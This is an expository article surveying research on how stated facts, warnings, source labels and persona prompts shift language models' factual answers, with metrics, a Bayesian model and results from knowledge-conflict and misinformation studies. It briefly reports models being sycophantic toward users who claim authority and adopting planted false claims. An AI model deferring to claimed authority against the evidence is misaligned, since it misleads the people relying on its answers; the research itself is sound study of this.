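# Specific evidence versus persona framing as ways to change a language model's factual answers

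## What is being compared, and how is a changed answer measured?

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Its answer to a factual question comes partly from its weights (the numbers set during training) and partly from whatever else is in the prompt, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. People who build on these models constantly use this to change answers without changing the weights. They paste in a relevant fact, ask the model to be careful, cite a source for a claim, or open with "You are an expert in" some subject.

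All four are called prompting, but they give the model different kinds of input. Two measures are useful for comparing them: how much the added text changes the model's answers, and whether it makes them more accurate. Added text can change many answers without improving accuracy, because a sentence that reliably leads a model to a right answer may lead it just as reliably to a wrong one.

### One question, four additions

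Take the question "How many confirmed moons does Saturn have?" According to Space Daily's *Saturn now has at least 285 confirmed moons* (2026), the official total rose from 146 to 285 in just over a year, after astronomers recognised 128 new moons in March 2025 and another 11 in March 2026. A model that learned mostly from older text would plausibly answer 146. That is a supposition and not a measurement, but it makes a convenient example. Someone who wants the current figure could put any of these ahead of the question:

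- a specific fact: "Saturn has 285 confirmed moons."
- a general warning: "Be careful, and check your answer for mistakes before you give it."
- a source attribution: "According to the Minor Planet Center, Saturn has 285 confirmed moons."
- a role framing: "You are a rigorous planetary astronomer."

A specific fact here means a statement, true or false, that gives the answer or directly implies it. "Astronomers have added 139 moons to the 146 that Saturn had" counts because the two numbers add up to the answer, 285. An old web page's statement that Saturn has 146 moons also counts, even though it is wrong.

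A general warning tells a model to be careful without identifying the wrong or right answer. *DRNOISE* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that search through documents, includes a typical one, which tells the agent to verify its answer against the evidence and keep searching "rather than stopping at the first plausible answer". Warnings resemble facts more as they become more specific. The same benchmark also cautions that some documents are summaries and that an answer stated in one is not authoritative on its own, which identifies the kind of document that contains the wrong value without naming the value.

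A source attribution needs a claim to attach to. Here, the claim is that new moons have been found, and the source is the Minor Planet Center, the clearing house that announced them (Cooper, *Astronomers keep finding new moons of Jupiter and Saturn*). To measure what the attribution adds, an experimenter has to keep the claim the same and change only the source label. *DRNOISE* presents the same false value as an anonymous forum post, a trade-publication review or an official audit report. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) phrase each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways, including an appeal to a reference work, hearsay ("I've heard that"), and strong or weak certainty.

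Role framing describes the model itself. Developers often put it in the system prompt, the instructions that precede the user's first message and apply to the whole conversation. The role can be an expert, as in "You are a rigorous planetary astronomer", but it can also be an ordinary person. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) adds a line to the start of its system prompt telling the model to rely on what a typical person of some nationality would consider correct. Neither prompt includes the number of moons a planet has. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) describes earlier findings on such prompts as mixed.

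Giving the model a role is different from stating the user's identity, though the two are easy to confuse. "You are an astronomer" gives the model a character, while "I am an astronomer" describes the user and risks sycophancy, meaning that the model agrees with the user because the user said it, whatever the evidence. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) varies the user's identity between novice and expert, and cites earlier studies in which a user's apparent authority or certainty made models more sycophantic. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, directly compare user identity with source attribution. One of their prompts reads "According to the verified source, the answer is" and the other reads "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is", each followed by the same wrong answer. Neither prompt tests role framing, even though one contains the word "expert",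 because both name an answer.

### Stored knowledge and knowledge conflict

Stored knowledge is what the model can answer from its weights with no help from the prompt. Experimenters estimate it by first asking the question alone, under what they usually call a neutral prompt. This estimate is imperfect because a right answer to a multiple-choice question can be a lucky guess. Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, note that a right answer under the neutral prompt does not prove the model knew it.

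A knowledge conflict occurs when the prompt contradicts what the model has stored in its weights. A common example, which Du and colleagues also use, is a prompt that says the capital of France is London and then asks for the capital of France. The prompt is wrong in that case, but it would be right if it gave an older model the current number of Saturn's moons. The model has to answer either way, and the form of the conflict doesn't show whether to trust the prompt or the weights.

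Whether the model followed the prompt and whether its answer is true need separate scores. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office, paired with a question about who holds it today. Copying the name from the passage is faithful but false, and the true answer has no support in the passage. If the question instead asks who held the office according to the document, the old name is correct. Someone who wants a correct answer to a factual question needs the truth score, but much of the experimental literature measures compliance with a planted claim, so a reader has to work out what those results imply about truth.

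### Corrections, flips, and why accuracy is not enough

Suppose an experimenter puts $N$ questions to a model and it gets $B$ of them right. The experimenter adds some text and asks again. Now $G$ of the wrong answers have become right (gains) and $L$ of the right answers have become wrong (losses). Then

- the correction rate is $G/(N-B)$, the share of initially wrong answers that the intervention makes right;
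- the flip rate is $L/B$, the share of initially right answers that it makes wrong;
- the change in accuracy is $(G-L)/N$.

The change in accuracy reflects only the difference between gains and losses. If a model gets 50 of 100 questions right, and a new prompt corrects 10 answers and breaks 10 others, accuracy is 50% before and after. Yet the correction rate and the flip rate are both 20%, and one answer in five has changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), which counts gains and losses separately for machine-written checks on chip designs, points out that accuracy can rise while a substantial share of the previously right results break.

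The net effect also depends on starting accuracy. Gains and losses balance when the ratio of correction rate to flip rate equals $B/(N-B)$. That ratio is one at 50% accuracy and four at 80%, so at 80% an intervention has to correct wrong answers at four times the rate at which it breaks right ones just to keep accuracy unchanged. The same prompt could therefore help a weak model and hurt a strong one, even if the correction and flip rates were identical in both.

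This kind of cancellation happens in practice. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant text, made up of random pseudo-words, before benchmark questions. They sampled each question 20 times with this text and 20 times without it. Grok 4.20, run without reasoning, gained 0.1 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark of academic subjects. But after subtracting an estimate of sampling noise, its chance of answering a given question correctly moved up or down by 5.4 points on average, and fell by 21.4 points on the worst-hit tenth of the questions. GPT-5.5 was steadier. Without reasoning, its accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, fell by 0.9 points from 50.0%, with an average movement of 2.4 points per question.

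That experiment is also a reason to be suspicious of small effects. If gibberish can change answers, a persona or a warning can also change them for reasons unrelated to its meaning. A good design therefore includes a filler sentence as a control. Kumar and Chopra tried a placebo note in the same format as their source cue, and it changed between 0.0% and 2.9% of answers. Ravikiran and Vohra used the filler "This question was selected from an evaluation set." They report accuracy under the filler but not how often it moved a model to the wrong option they were tracking, so readers can't tell whether their smallest effects are larger than the filler's.

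Studies differ in what they count as a flip. Kumar and Chopra ask each question in three forms: with no source, with a verified source supporting the right answer, and with the same source supporting a wrong one. They count a flip only if the model answered the bare question correctly and then gave the specific wrong answer that the source endorsed. Ravikiran and Vohra use a similar measure with multiple-choice options. In their results, GPT-5.4 picked the suggested wrong option in 21.4% of cases overall, but in only 10.1% of cases where it had first been right. Starting from right answers matters because much of the overall rate consists of errors the model might have made anyway. In *Are You Sure?* (2023), an older experiment, the user challenges the model's answer. Its "wrong to flip" rate is broader than a correction rate because it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

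A warning might also make the model decline to answer more questions, and depending on the denominator, a refusal can look like an improvement. Huang separates the error rate among answered questions from the error rate among all questions. If a model declines 40 of 100 questions and gets 12 of the other 60 wrong, its error rate is 20% among answered questions and 12% among all questions. The second rate is lower because its denominator includes the 40 questions left unanswered.

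All of these are counts of changed answers. A finer measure is the log-probability margin, the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to two answers:

$$M = \log p(\text{answer 1}) - \log p(\text{answer 2}).$$

A margin of zero means the model is evenly split between the two answers. In some of their tests, Kumar and Chopra subtract the correct answer's score from the wrong one's, so a positive margin there means the model favors the wrong answer. The margin captures shifts that are too small to change the model's answer. However, calculating it requires access to the model's probabilities, and someone has to choose the two answers in advance.

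### A Bayesian way of thinking about it

Bayes' rule, in the form that compares two possibilities, gives a convenient way to keep track of all this:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Odds are the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the new evidence would be if the first answer were true than if the second were. For a model, the prior odds stand for the odds it gives under the neutral prompt, and the likelihood ratio stands for the factor by which added text multiplies them. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The log odds are the margin $M$, so the change in $M$ when the text is added is the logarithm of the ratio.

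The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a model divides its probability between two answers, 285 and 146, and gives the right one 20%, which is odds of 0.25. A specific fact with a ratio of 50 raises the odds to 12.5, which is a probability of $12.5/13.5$, or 93%. A role with a ratio of 1.5 raises the odds to 0.375, which is a probability of 27%. A warning that favours neither answer has a ratio of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

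Suppose a newer model already gives 285 a probability of 80% and is then shown the old web page. The odds of the false answer, 146, start at 0.25. The page multiplies them by the same ratio of 50, which raises the probability of 146 to 93%. The arithmetic is the same whichever answer is true. A warning can help here if it leads the model to discount the page. If the ratio drops from 50 to 5, for example, the probability of 146 rises only to 56%, though 146 is still the more likely answer.

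| Text in the prompt | Answer it bears on | Ratio | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True fact | right | 50 | 20% | 93% |
| Role | right | 1.5 | 20% | 27% |
| Warning alone | right | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| False fact | wrong | 50 | 20% | 93% |
| False fact and warning | wrong | 5 | 20% | 56% |

The table doesn't show how the warning affects true claims. If the warning cuts every claim's ratio to 5, a true claim raises the probability of the right answer to only 56%, instead of 93%. A warning improves answers overall only if it discounts false claims more than true ones, or if false claims are common enough to make distrusting every claim worthwhile.

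The frame also predicts which answers will change. If the model always gives the more likely of the two answers, a ratio of 1.5 turns a wrong answer right only if the right one already had a probability above 40%. With a ratio of 50, the threshold is about 2%. A role with a weak effect would therefore change answers mainly on questions where the two answers were already close in probability. Zhang and colleagues' findings on irrelevant text loosely fit this prediction. A model's uncertainty about a question was modestly associated with how much its performance changed (a rank correlation of 0.21 in their stricter estimate), and almost not at all with whether it got better or worse.

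There is some evidence that Bayes' rule describes models' behaviour well in a narrow setting, but using the rule here does not imply that models compute it. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, up to 128 example answers in the style of a persona. They also pushed the model's internal state along a direction associated with that persona. Treating the examples as evidence and the push as a change in prior odds, they predicted the model's yes-or-no answers in conditions not used in the fit, with a correlation of 0.98. But the fit is to averages over many prompts, the theory compares only a concept with its absence, and most of the tests concerned personas, not disputed facts. Evidence also accumulated less than proportionally with the number of examples, so ratios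 from several sentences shouldn't simply be multiplied.

Ravikiran and Vohra attributed a wrong option to a source "that is correct N% of the time", with N set to 20, 50 or 90. A Bayesian reader's response should depend heavily on N. Gemma-4-31B's did, as it switched to the wrong option in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of the cases where it had first been right. Qwen3-32B's switching rate barely changed, at 27.3%, 28.2% and 25.9%. Ravikiran and Vohra do not regard this as a test of calibration, since they did not measure the models' initial confidence. Still, a likelihood ratio has to be estimated for each model and each wording, because it can't be inferred from the meaning of the sentence.

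One hypothesis is that a specific fact supplies an answer, possibly one that the weights never held, while source attributions and warnings change how much the model relies on what the prompt already contains, and a role only shifts which stored answers are likely. If so, false facts should change answers about as much as true ones when the starting odds are the same. Roles should correct about as many answers as they break, mostly on questions where the model was nearly evenly split between a right and a wrong answer. The hypothesis would be wrong about roles if "You are a planetary astronomer" regularly produced answers that the bare question almost never did. It would be wrong about warnings if a plain request for care, with no claim in the prompt to discount, corrected many more answers than it broke, perhaps because the model then worked through the question more thoroughly. Even if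 facts had a much larger effect than the other methods, that might be merely because a fact states the answer.

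## What does a specific fact in the prompt do?

A fact in the prompt competes with what the model's weights store about the same question. To choose its next word, a model gives every candidate a score, and both the weights and the prompt contribute to that score. When someone asks for the capital of France, the weights raise the score of "Paris". If the prompt also states that the capital is London, that sentence raises the score of "London", partly through components that copy words from earlier in the text. The model usually gives the answer with the higher total score. The sentence doesn't change the weights, so the model answers "Paris" again once the sentence is removed.

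When a claim in the prompt contradicts what a model learned in training, the model's answer can follow either one. Early experiments suggested opposite conclusions about which it usually follows, and much of the difference came from how the experimenters wrote their false claims.

### Early experiments on knowledge conflict

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, took questions that a model answered correctly from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name of the same kind. One altered passage states that the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When they asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered Germany. To summarise such results, they compared how often the model kept its original answer ($K$) with how often it switched to the one in the passage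 ($S$):

$$\text{memorization ratio} = \frac{K}{K + S}.$$

A ratio of zero means that the model follows the passage whenever it gives one of the two.

Their main model was T5, a text generator they trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from its training set and 1.5% on test questions whose answers had never come up in training. As T5 grew from 60 million to 11 billion parameters (its learned weights), the ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50%.

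The ratio leaves out cases where the model gives neither answer. When a passage defined "El Pollo Loco" as "Chile", T5 translated the name as "the oiled bird". Longpre and colleagues looked at 40 such answers and judged that nearly half had no basis in the passage. So a false fact can stop a model from giving the right answer without making it give the false one.

T5 often ignored passages because it had been trained on passages retrieved by a search tool, some of which were irrelevant. When Longpre and colleagues trained it on worse search results, the ratio went up. When they added altered passages to its training, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and below 8.5% on a trivia set, for a model that saw several passages per question during training. How strongly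 a language model resists the prompt therefore depends at least partly on its training.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names had also made the false passages too easy to dismiss. A passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument still points to Washington. They built more coherent conflicts in four steps:

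1. They asked a model a question and had it write out background supporting its answer.
2. They picked a different answer and had ChatGPT write a passage supporting that one from scratch.
3. They used a separate classifier to check that each passage supported its answer.
4. They dropped questions on which the model changed its answer after reading its own background passage, since its stored answer wasn't firm.

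Each model then chose between its stored answer, the other answer and "Uncertain". The models mostly kept their stored answers when the passages had swapped names, as T5 often had, but mostly gave them up when the passages were coherent. The table gives memorization ratios for different mixtures of passages on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Passages for the stored answer | Passages for the other answer | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Llama2-7B |
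|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3.7% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
| 1 | 2 | 30.0% | 50.3% | 34.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 43.0% | 65.4% | 58.4% |
| 2 | 2 | 63.3% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 1 | 86.2% | 91.0% | 83.7% |
| 2 | 0 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 91.7% |

It is doubtful that the models' preference for passages that match their stored answers is confirmation bias, as Xie and colleagues call it. Two equally good passages on opposite sides should cancel out and leave the prior odds unchanged. Because the experimenters kept only questions with firm stored answers, a Bayesian reader would keep the stored answer nearly every time. ChatGPT kept it only 43% of the time, so if anything it gave its own knowledge too little weight. The rise to 63.3% when each side was given another passage is harder to explain this way, although some of the added passages came from human-written sources such as Wikipedia and may have been better evidence.

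Two features of the design limit what the memorization ratio shows about truth. The instructions told the models to answer from the evidence, so a low ratio partly reflects how well they followed instructions. Xie and colleagues also kept questions that a model had initially got wrong, so the ratio counts corrections and new errors the same way. In one of their examples, the model's stored answer named the wrong producer for the film *The Cardinal*, and the conflicting passage named the right one, Otto Preminger. Switching answers there was a correction, while switching from Paris to Néma as the capital of France, another of their examples, replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

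### What decides which answer wins

A model's confidence in its own answer is the most direct factor in whether it adopts a different one from the prompt. Wu, Wu and Zou (2024), in *ClashEval*, assembled more than 1,200 questions in areas such as drug dosages and Olympic records, altered the answers in the accompanying documents by small or large amounts, and gave these documents to six models. The models replaced their own correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time. They switched more often when they had assigned a low probability to their first answer.

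Familiarity with the subject works in the same direction, presumably because training data contains more about famous subjects and so makes a model more confident about them. Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia page views to measure how well known each subject was. When the prompt contained one passage supporting GPT-4's stored answer and one contradicting it, the model kept that answer about 80% of the time on the most popular subjects, well above its average.

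*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) offers a finer way to measure all this, with two scores. The persuasion score belongs to a context $c$ (the added text) and a question $q$. It measures how far the context moves the model's whole spread of probability over answers $a$:

$$\psi(c, q) = \sum_a p(a \mid c, q)\,\log_2 \frac{p(a \mid c, q)}{p(a \mid q)}.$$

This quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. It is zero if the context doesn't change the model's answer probabilities. In the illustrative Saturn example, the divergence is about 1.8 bits for the stated fact, which raised the probability of the right answer from 20% to 93%, and about 0.02 bits for the role, which raised it from 20% to 27%.

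The susceptibility score belongs to the question alone. It is the average persuasion score over many contexts:

$$\chi(q) = \sum_c p(c)\,\psi(c, q).$$

If $p(a \mid q)$ is the average over those contexts, this equals the mutual information between context and answer, which measures how much knowing which context was in the prompt tells you about the model's answer. A question about a famous person should have low susceptibility, because the answer changes little with the context.

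If a model never knew the original answer, its memorization ratio will be near zero even if contexts barely move its probabilities. Susceptibility can show that the contexts had little effect. For open questions, a higher memorization ratio mostly went with lower susceptibility, as one would expect, but for closed questions it mostly went with higher susceptibility, so a result on one measure may not hold on the other.

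The plausibility of the claim also matters. Longpre and colleagues replaced answers with things of the wrong kind, such as the United Nations in place of Saint Peter at the gates of heaven. When the true answer was a number or date and the substitute was a name, T5 kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. Wu and colleagues found that models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model had resisted a coherent passage and found that most involved common sense that was hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the stored answer.

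A model rejects absurd claims, which a human reader would probably catch anyway. It is more likely to accept a subtle error, such as a slightly wrong dosage.

Competing evidence then changes how often a model keeps its stored answer, as the table shows, but so does the order of the passages. With one passage on each side, Llama2-7B kept its stored answer 33.3% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second. GPT-4's rate hardly changed, at 60.9% and 62.7%. Passage order alone doesn't justify a swing of nearly 50 points, so experiments that test small models with only one order deserve some suspicion.

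### The same claim in different words

Most of these experiments state the false fact in a plain sentence or a passage. Du and colleagues held the claim fixed and varied its phrasing, using models from three open families, Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. After each phrasing of a claim such as "London is the capital of France", they asked two yes-or-no questions, one about Paris and one about London. A model counted as following the claim only if it answered no about Paris and yes about London, and as following its memory only if it did the reverse. The context-following rate is the number of cases that followed the claim divided by the number that followed either the claim or memory, so it equals one minus the memorization ratio. They used only facts for which the model answered both questions correctly without the claim, so every case that followed the claim was a flip from a correct answer.

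Commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France" ranked among the most effective phrasings, along with emotional appeals and appeals to authority. Tentative claims ("might be") ranked among the least effective. These findings appear in both the conference paper and Du and colleagues' revised preprint. The preprint also lists formal wording, suppositions and the tone of someone talking to a child ("Okay sweetie, so the capital of France is London") among the effective phrasings, and counterfactuals, questions and reports of what somebody else believes among the ineffective ones.

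Some of these results are reasonable responses to the wording. After "Suppose London is the capital of France", answering yes to "Is London the capital of France?" is reasonable within the supposition and doesn't show that the model has accepted the claim. A sensible reader would also discount a claim hedged with "might be". The child-directed tone is a better example of wording that changes answers without adding evidence. The statistical test compares the phrasings' average ranks across models, so a phrasing can rank reliably high while raising the context-following rate only a little.

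Larger Llama and Gemma models followed the false claims less often than smaller ones. The 1-billion-parameter Gemma chat model followed them almost every time. Du and colleagues speculate that larger models store more and so have stronger priors. The test used only facts each model already knew, so each model faced a different set. But this selection would tend to hide the trend, because larger models presumably know more obscure facts, on which they should be easier to sway. The Qwen3 chat models are an exception, with high rates at every size. The largest model in the study has about 30 billion parameters, so the trend may not hold for the biggest commercial systems.

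Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw text predictor (a base model) into an assistant, also tended to reduce context-following. But the tuned version of Qwen3-8B followed claims more than its base version did, by 10.6% in the conference paper and 18.1% in the revision. The revision explains the general drop by noting that tuning teaches models to attend more strongly to instructions and demonstrations in the prompt, but that seems like a reason to expect more context-following.

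Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) appear to contradict this finding in *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*. They concluded that instruction tuning makes models more likely to accept misinformation from a user. They gave models a paragraph arguing for a wrong multiple-choice option, either in the user's turn or in the assistant's own earlier turn. All four base models accepted the misinformation more often when it was in the assistant's turn. After tuning, three of the four accepted it more often when it was in the user's turn; Qwen2.5-7B was the exception.

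The two findings can both be true. Han and colleagues compared which part of the conversation carries the most weight in base and tuned models, while Du and colleagues measured how often models follow a claim overall. A tuned model could resist more false claims in total and still weigh user messages more heavily than its own earlier messages.

Han and colleagues also found that putting the paragraph in its own user message, before the question, raised acceptance by 5 to 8 percentage points in most models compared with putting everything in one message, and by 22 points on average in Mistral-7B. Adding two more paragraphs that argued for the same wrong option didn't consistently raise acceptance further, which is another reason not to multiply likelihood ratios sentence by sentence. The study's prompt asked for an answer "based on the document", so here too some of the measured susceptibility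 is the model following instructions.

### Repeating a fact and drawing its consequences

If a prompt states that Saturn has 285 moons, a model can answer "How many moons does Saturn have?" by copying the number. To answer "Does Saturn have more than 200 moons?", it must also compare that number with 200. Other questions require the model to combine the new fact with what it learned in training. If the prompt states that London is the capital of France, the consistent answer to "Which river runs through the French capital?" is the Thames. But the model's training data also contains many sentences that link the French capital directly to the Seine, and nothing in the prompt contradicts those.

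Researchers who study knowledge editing (changing particular facts in a model) have tested this distinction. In *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?*, Zheng and colleagues (2023) edited facts through the prompt alone. They accompanied each new fact with three kinds of worked examples, which showed the model how to repeat a new fact, apply it to a reworded question and leave unrelated answers unchanged. This method worked about as well as changing the model's weights and had fewer side effects.

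*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tests whether giving a model a new fact also changes its answers about facts that follow from it. For example, a model given the fact that Jack Depp is the son of Johnny Depp should also answer that he is the brother of Lily-Rose Depp. On a benchmark of about 5,000 edits, methods that rewrite the model's weights often failed to change these related answers. Placing the new fact in the prompt scored best among the methods compared.

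Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2026), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning*, gave models premises that contradicted stored facts and asked questions that required several steps of reasoning. The models often relied only on their stored knowledge. A fact in the prompt can therefore change the answer to the question it addresses without changing the answers to related questions.

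The two-question test in Du and colleagues' study involves a very small inference of this kind. To reject Paris after reading about London, a model has to apply the rule that a country has one capital. A model that accepts both cities has repeated the claim about London without inferring that it rules out Paris. The context-following rate excludes these mixed cases from its denominator, so it can't show how common they are. Xie and colleagues' multi-step questions don't isolate inference either, because their passages already contained arguments for the final answer.

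### When the model should have copied the error

Sometimes a user wants a model to keep the mistakes in a text. A teacher who asks for a summary of a student's essay needs to know that the student called Confucius an American philosopher of the Civil War period. A summary that calls him a Chinese philosopher of the Spring and Autumn period is correct about Confucius but misrepresents the essay. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Factuality*, call this kind of error harmful factuality hallucination.

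The researchers replaced names in 1,000 Wikipedia texts using two methods. One added random noise to a word's numerical representation and took the nearest word in the vocabulary, which might turn Einstein into Bohr. The other had GPT-4o choose a plausible substitute of the same type. They then asked models to summarise or rephrase the altered texts, without mentioning possible errors, and counted a case as harmful factuality if the output contained the original name and not the substitute.

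In summaries of texts altered by the noise method, GPT-4o restored 5.35% of the original names. This rate is low because summaries leave most names out. In 83.34% of cases, GPT-4o's summary contained neither the original name nor the altered one. Among the cases where at least one appeared, these figures give a restoration rate of about 32%. The equivalent rate is about 20% for Llama-3.1-8B and about 6% for Llama-3.2-1B, a much smaller model. Larger models again relied more on what they had stored, which here made their summaries less faithful to the user's text.

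Substitutes chosen by GPT-4o produced far fewer corrections. In summaries of those texts that mentioned either name, GPT-4o restored the original about 10% of the time. A plausible reason is that these substitutes fit the text better. The noise method replaces a name of several words with a single vocabulary item, which may leave an obviously wrong word. This would match Xie and colleagues' finding that models resist clumsy edits and accept fluent ones. It would also mean that the correction rate depends heavily on how noticeable the error is.

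GPT-4o restored 11.81% of altered names in the first quarter of a text and 0.97% in the last quarter. Li and colleagues attribute this twelvefold difference partly to attention favouring early words, but summaries also mention early names much more often. Among names that appeared in the summary in either form, the rates are about 41% and 21%, only about a twofold difference.

Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, are more robust, but their data are mixed. The reasoning model o1 restored fewer names than GPT-4o, but o4-mini had the highest rate of any model in summaries of the noise-altered texts, at 7.65%.

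Li and colleagues roughly halved harmful factuality in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by telling the models to "Only use the context and knowledge in the given text" and not to use their own knowledge. This is the right instruction for summarising a student's essay, but for a factual question with an unreliable document attached, the model would have to ignore its own knowledge, which is its main defence against errors in the document.

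### The same force in both directions

The persuasion score treats true and false facts alike because its formula, like the odds calculation for Saturn's moons, doesn't include whether a fact is true. The model can distinguish true facts from false ones only by using what it has stored and any other evidence in the prompt.

In practice, true facts tend to change a model's answer more easily than false ones, because a well-trained model usually gives true answers a higher starting probability. Confidence also provides some protection against false statements if the model is mostly right when it is sure. This protection is weakest on obscure subjects and recent changes, where people most need to supply facts. For example, a model whose training ended when Saturn had 146 known moons may be sure of that number, which makes it harder to correct.

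Longpre and colleagues' training experiment shows how hard it is to teach a model to use true passages without also teaching it to accept false ones. After they trained T5 on altered passages, its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on ordinary questions with unfamiliar answers and from 21.4% to 25.8% on a set of news questions, because it had learned to rely on the passage and the passages in those tests were genuine. The same training cut its memorization ratio on altered passages to 2.6% or less, so it almost never went back to the true answer when the passage was false.

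## What does a general warning do?

A general warning contains no answer, so it can only change how a model uses the information it already has. It can help a model reject a false claim about the capital of France, because the model learned the correct answer in training. But it can also lead an older model to reject the true number of Saturn's moons, because that model learned an outdated count.

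If the prompt contains no claim for the model to discount, a warning could help only by making the model work more carefully, and that effect needs a separate test.

### When distrust pays

A simplified model shows when a warning should help. Suppose a language model repeats whatever answer a passage gives, unless a warning makes it disregard the passage and answer from stored knowledge. Let

- $f$ be the share of passages that are false,
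- $a$ be the accuracy of the model's stored knowledge,
- $d_F$ and $d_T$ be the shares of false and true passages that the warned model disregards.

If $a$ is the same for questions with true and false passages, the warning changes accuracy by

$$\Delta = f\,d_F\,a - (1-f)\,d_T\,(1-a).$$

The first term counts cases where the model disregards a false passage and answers correctly. The second counts cases where it disregards a true passage and answers incorrectly.

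If the model can never answer correctly without a passage ($a = 0$), the first term is zero and the warning can't raise accuracy, however good the model is at detecting false passages. Detecting them is still useful if the model may decline to answer or act.

If the model disregards true and false passages at the same rate, the warning helps only when $a > 1 - f$, that is, when the model's own knowledge is right more often than the passages are. If 90% of passages are true, the model would need to be more than 90% accurate by itself. If it disregards false passages four times as often as true ones, it would need to be more than about 69% accurate.

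### A warning about a document

Han and colleagues tested a warning on questions that came with a misleading document. In the system prompt, they asked the model to answer based on the document. With the warning, they also told it to choose "based on your own knowledge" if the document appeared to contain incorrect information.

On questions from Natural Questions, the warning reduced GPT-4o's acceptance of misinformation by 69.1 percentage points and GPT-4o mini's by 20.1, averaged over three ways of presenting the document. The chart's caption describes these numbers as percentage changes, so they may be relative reductions. The warning barely changed acceptance in four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

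The smaller models mostly failed to go back to their right answers, which is surprising because the measure includes only questions that each model had answered correctly without the document. Han and colleagues suggest that the proprietary models follow system prompts more strictly. The smaller models' knowledge may also have been less secure. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, GPT-4o mini 78.3%, and the open models 60% to 64%. The questions were multiple choice, so some of the smaller models' right answers were probably guesses, and a guess gives a model little reason to think that a document is wrong. The prompt also forbade any explanation, so the models couldn't check the document's claims in writing before answering.

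All the documents in this test supported a wrong option. A model that ignored every document would have got a perfect score, so the experiment provides no information about $d_T$.

### One sentence of scepticism in a debate

In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) tested a warning with both false and true passages. Three copies of a model discussed a question over several turns and then voted on the answer. Some or all of the copies received a passage of "extra information".

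The debates used three sets of questions: Complex Web Questions (factual questions that take several steps), ETHICS (whether most people would find an action ethical) and WinoGrande (which of two options fits a blank). Llama-3.3-70B wrote a false fact for each question, and the debates used only the false facts that two other models judged to point to a wrong answer. The results therefore apply to unusually effective misinformation.

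Every copy's instructions included a one-sentence warning that any extra information "may be unreliable or incorrect", asking the copy to verify it against its own knowledge and the task. The table gives accuracy when all three copies read the false passage.

| Questions | Model | No passage | False passage | False passage and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex Web Questions | Llama-3.3-70B | 51.0% | 37.8% | 41.8% |
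| | GLM-4.7-Flash | 48.0% | 24.5% | 35.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 54.1% | 28.6% | 44.9% |
| ETHICS | Llama-3.3-70B | 90.4% | 43.0% | 53.5% |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | 87.7% | 48.2% | 64.0% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 88.6% | 42.1% | 56.1% |
| WinoGrande | Llama-3.3-70B | 83.1% | 50.3% | 58.5% |
| | GLM-4.7-Flash | 87.4% | 45.4% | 61.7% |
| | GPT-OSS-120B | 85.2% | 47.5% | 65.0% |

The warning raised accuracy in all nine cases, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all but one, Llama on the factual questions. If the warning only makes models ignore the passage, it can at best restore accuracy to roughly its level without a passage. By that standard, the warning recovered between about a fifth and two thirds of the accuracy lost to the false passage.

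Llama gained least on ETHICS and WinoGrande as well. Becker and colleagues ran the other two as reasoning models, so one explanation is that noticing a false claim takes some reasoning. But the comparison covers only three models, and Llama also wrote the false passages.

When only one copy had received the false passage, the warning helped in fewer cases, because the other two could often outvote that copy anyway. Becker and colleagues also tried a verifier, an additional model call that listed unsupported claims in the finished discussion before the vote. It never raised accuracy, and on ETHICS it lowered it by 7 to 8 points for Llama and GLM. They think the verifier came too late, after the copies had already stated their solutions. However, they tested it only with one misinformed copy, so there was also less lost accuracy to recover.

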